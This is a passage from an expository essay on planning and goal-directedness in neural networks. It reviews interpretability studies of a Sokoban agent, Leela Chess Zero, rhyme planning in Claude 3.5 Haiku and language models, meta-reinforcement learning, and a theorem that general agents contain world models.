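|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the information the probe found changed the network's behavior in the expected way, which is evidence that the network uses it. The probe alone could not show this, because a probe can pick up information that a network never uses. The paths also describe outcomes, since they show where the boxes will go. So this network, trained without a model, acts on a represented outcome. It also has something close to an instrumental belief, because its plan connects particular pushes with a box's arrival at a target. Bush and colleagues have less evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and rely on examples in which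 a better plan replaced a worse one.

### What makes one path win

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict the movements of boxes 50 steps ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. Making it wait six steps before moving eliminated about three quarters of this early circling. The agent had apparently learned to give up some reward for more time to compute. The researchers also looked for a number representing how good each possible plan was, but didn't find one.

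A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network might choose without such a number. It identifies groups of numbers in the network, called path channels. Each channel has one number per square and represents pushing a box in a certain direction. Clearing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the agent's success rate by about 58 percent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by about 11 percent.

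The connections between path channels carry activity from one square to the square where a push would move a box, so they encode part of what the planner at the lever stores as T(s, a, s′), the effect of an action in a situation. Paths start at targets and boxes, and these connections extend them. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases the part that led to the wall. When two paths compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

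Taufeeque and colleagues compare activity in the path channels to Q, the value of an action in a situation, because this activity determines which push the agent chooses. But the activity differs from the values that the training reward implies. Each step reduced the reward, so a long path should be worth less than a short one, yet the activity doesn't reflect a path's length. The agent usually chooses short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. They conclude that the network has a learned value function that differs from its training reward.

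This agent would go on solving puzzles if they stopped bringing reward, because its weights no longer change. That shows it isn't pursuing reward, but it may still value getting boxes onto targets. A planner whose model permanently assigned a value of 10 to a box on a target would also continue without reward. In the lever example, the planner stopped pressing because the value it assigned to food fell. The closest equivalent here would be to weaken the connections through which targets start paths, and see whether the agent leaves the boxes alone or pushes them around anyway.

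Without that experiment, the Sokoban agent is a good but incomplete candidate for desire. It has a definite object, finds new means when a route fails, and can accept one target in place of another. It meets the planners-only standard if assigning a fixed positive value to a represented outcome is enough. But the standard may also require that value to change when the outcome's worth changes, and nobody has shown that the agent's does. The agent may plan how to reach a goal that it pursues out of habit.

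### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search, so it produced each move in one pass through its 15 layers. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them.

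If the network looks ahead, its first move should depend on information about the third move, which is the player's own next move after the opponent replies. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activity at one square into a run on the real board. When they replaced the activity at the square where the third move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell on average by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Replacing the activity at the most influential unrelated square would lower it to only about 37 percent.

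The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers that the network computes for each position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50 percent to 18 percent. A simple probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

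The network also seems to use information about what the third move would achieve. Some of its connections follow the way a particular piece moves, such as a knight's jump. When the researchers blocked those that carried information about what the piece could do after its third move, the correct first move became much less likely in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this depends heavily on the position.

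Leela's network learned by matching the results of searches that an earlier network had guided, so it is not a pure case of planning that emerged from reward. In this respect it resembles the chess network that imitates an engine. But it now looks ahead without an external search, and its predictions affect its choice.

The network sometimes finds the correct move but plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if its processing had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layer chose another, usually a quieter one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When the researchers reduced the network's late-layer preference for avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of them.

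The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97 percent of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. So the network had found the better move and could rate its result correctly, but still chose another. As with the CoinRun critic, an evaluation that doesn't guide the action can't show that the action expresses a desire.

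Playing safe is usually sensible in ordinary games, so these failures resemble slips in which a generally useful tendency overrides a plan. When the network solves a puzzle, an outcome it represents helps determine its move, but this doesn't show that it chooses the move because it values winning. Training rewarded the network for matching the move a search would have chosen, and the future moves it represents could simply be good evidence about which move that is.

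### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model, which produces text one piece at a time, looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. It used its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line of a couplet described someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The second line needed to rhyme with this and make sense, and the model ended it with "rabbit".

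The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before it to fit. In another test, they activated features for a chosen word at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

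*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a strict standard for this kind of planning. A representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". Some models met this standard in simple sentences. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

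Comparisons between models also show why researchers have to alter the activity they find rather than only read it. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, a simple probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and it could do so better in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B used that information when it wrote the line. In the others, the information was at most a prediction, with no detectable effect at that point. In contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports mechanisms similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's in other language models. It is therefore unclear how widespread the ability is, and none of these results establishes what the newest models do.

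Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" as an outcome, and this representation shaped the words before it, but there is no evidence that the model valued the rhyme. The second line of a couplet usually rhymes with the first, so a network that only predicts text would also do better by settling on the rhyme early. Because the model writes the text, its predictions are self-fulfilling, which makes expecting a rhyme hard to distinguish from pursuing one. Inserting an awkward word mid-line to see whether the model still rhymed would not separate the two, because a good predictor of what poets write would also find a way to rhyme.

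### Adapting with fixed weights

The frozen policy keeps pressing partly because it has no memory. A recurrent network can adapt even with fixed weights, because its activity carries information from one step to the next. Guez and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2018) to support the idea that such networks can learn model-based behavior.

Wang and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many versions of a task that rewarded different actions. At each step, the network received its last action and last reward as part of its input. No single action was best across all the versions, so training favored weights that made good use of recent results. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the network new versions. It tried the actions, kept track of the results in its activity and settled on the better one. Slow changes to the weights during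 training had given the network a faster way to learn while its weights stayed fixed.

They also tested the network on a two-stage task, similar to the three-stage game that Keramati and colleagues gave students. With its weights fixed, the network's choices followed the planner's pattern, including switching the first choice after a rare transition that led to a reward.

The network could have produced this result without predicting where its choices would lead. Training might have taught it a rule such as "switch after a rare transition followed by a reward". Following that rule would require telling rare transitions from common ones, but not representing a future outcome or its value. Behavior that matches a planner's in one familiar task is therefore weaker evidence of planning than the altered plans in Sokoban.

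Suppose a network of this kind had trained in many episodes at the lever, with food that was sometimes good and sometimes worthless. It might give up after one useless press, sooner than the cached-value learner, but it would still have needed that press. If it tasted the bad food elsewhere and then groomed immediately instead of pressing, it would pass the devaluation test. But if its training had included such episodes, it might only have learned to groom after a bad taste. A better test would be to show it that one new lever produces the same food and another produces water. If it then tasted bad food, avoided the new food lever and pressed the water lever, without having practiced that combination, it would be much more likely to be acting on what each lever produced.

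### What pursuing many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, however it was built, contains a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They also prove that the agent's choices alone are enough to recover this model.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can consist of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If n is greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate T̂ of each transition probability T(s, a, s′), with an error no larger than

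|T̂ − T| ≤ √[2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an outcome follows an action half the time, a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 steps gives an estimate of that probability with an error of at most 0.1. With 201 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.05. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the maximum error for 51 steps rises to about 0.14.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever produces food on 70 percent of presses. An experimenter asks the agent to press ten times and lets it choose between two ways to succeed, getting food at most six times or more than six times. The agent shows its choice by its first action. A capable agent picks "more than six", which has a 65 percent chance. If the dividing line moves to seven, it picks "at most seven", which has a 62 percent chance. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability of food is close to 70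 percent.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must have at least two actions, see its situation fully, and always respond the same way to the same history and goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with what happens immediately after their next action don't need a model. Neither the cached-value learner nor the frozen policy takes goals as input, so the theorem doesn't imply that either contains a model.

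Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say that it proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, but looking up an entry involves no prediction, and the experimenter who recovers the probabilities would do all the inference.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent values any outcome, because the agent's goal comes from outside. An agent that switches at once from getting food to getting water when its instructions change behaves as a planner would, but it might want food and then water, want only to follow instructions, or want nothing at all. The theorem guarantees only information that would be useful for prediction, which is less than the planners-only standard requires.

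The theorem rules out, for the agents and environments it covers, the defense that enough habits could produce fully flexible behavior without containing any information about what actions lead to. A collection of habits that could handle enough multi-step goals would contain this information, which a single cached value lacks, even if the habits never used it to predict anything.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see everything, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. One remaining limit is that if every situation looks the same to an agent, its choices may not reveal the transition probabilities at all.

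Real agents are also better at some goals than others. In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this unevenness by seeking guarantees about individual transitions. With such guarantees, an agent's competence might show that it has accurate information about what the lever does without showing whether it has any about the tray.
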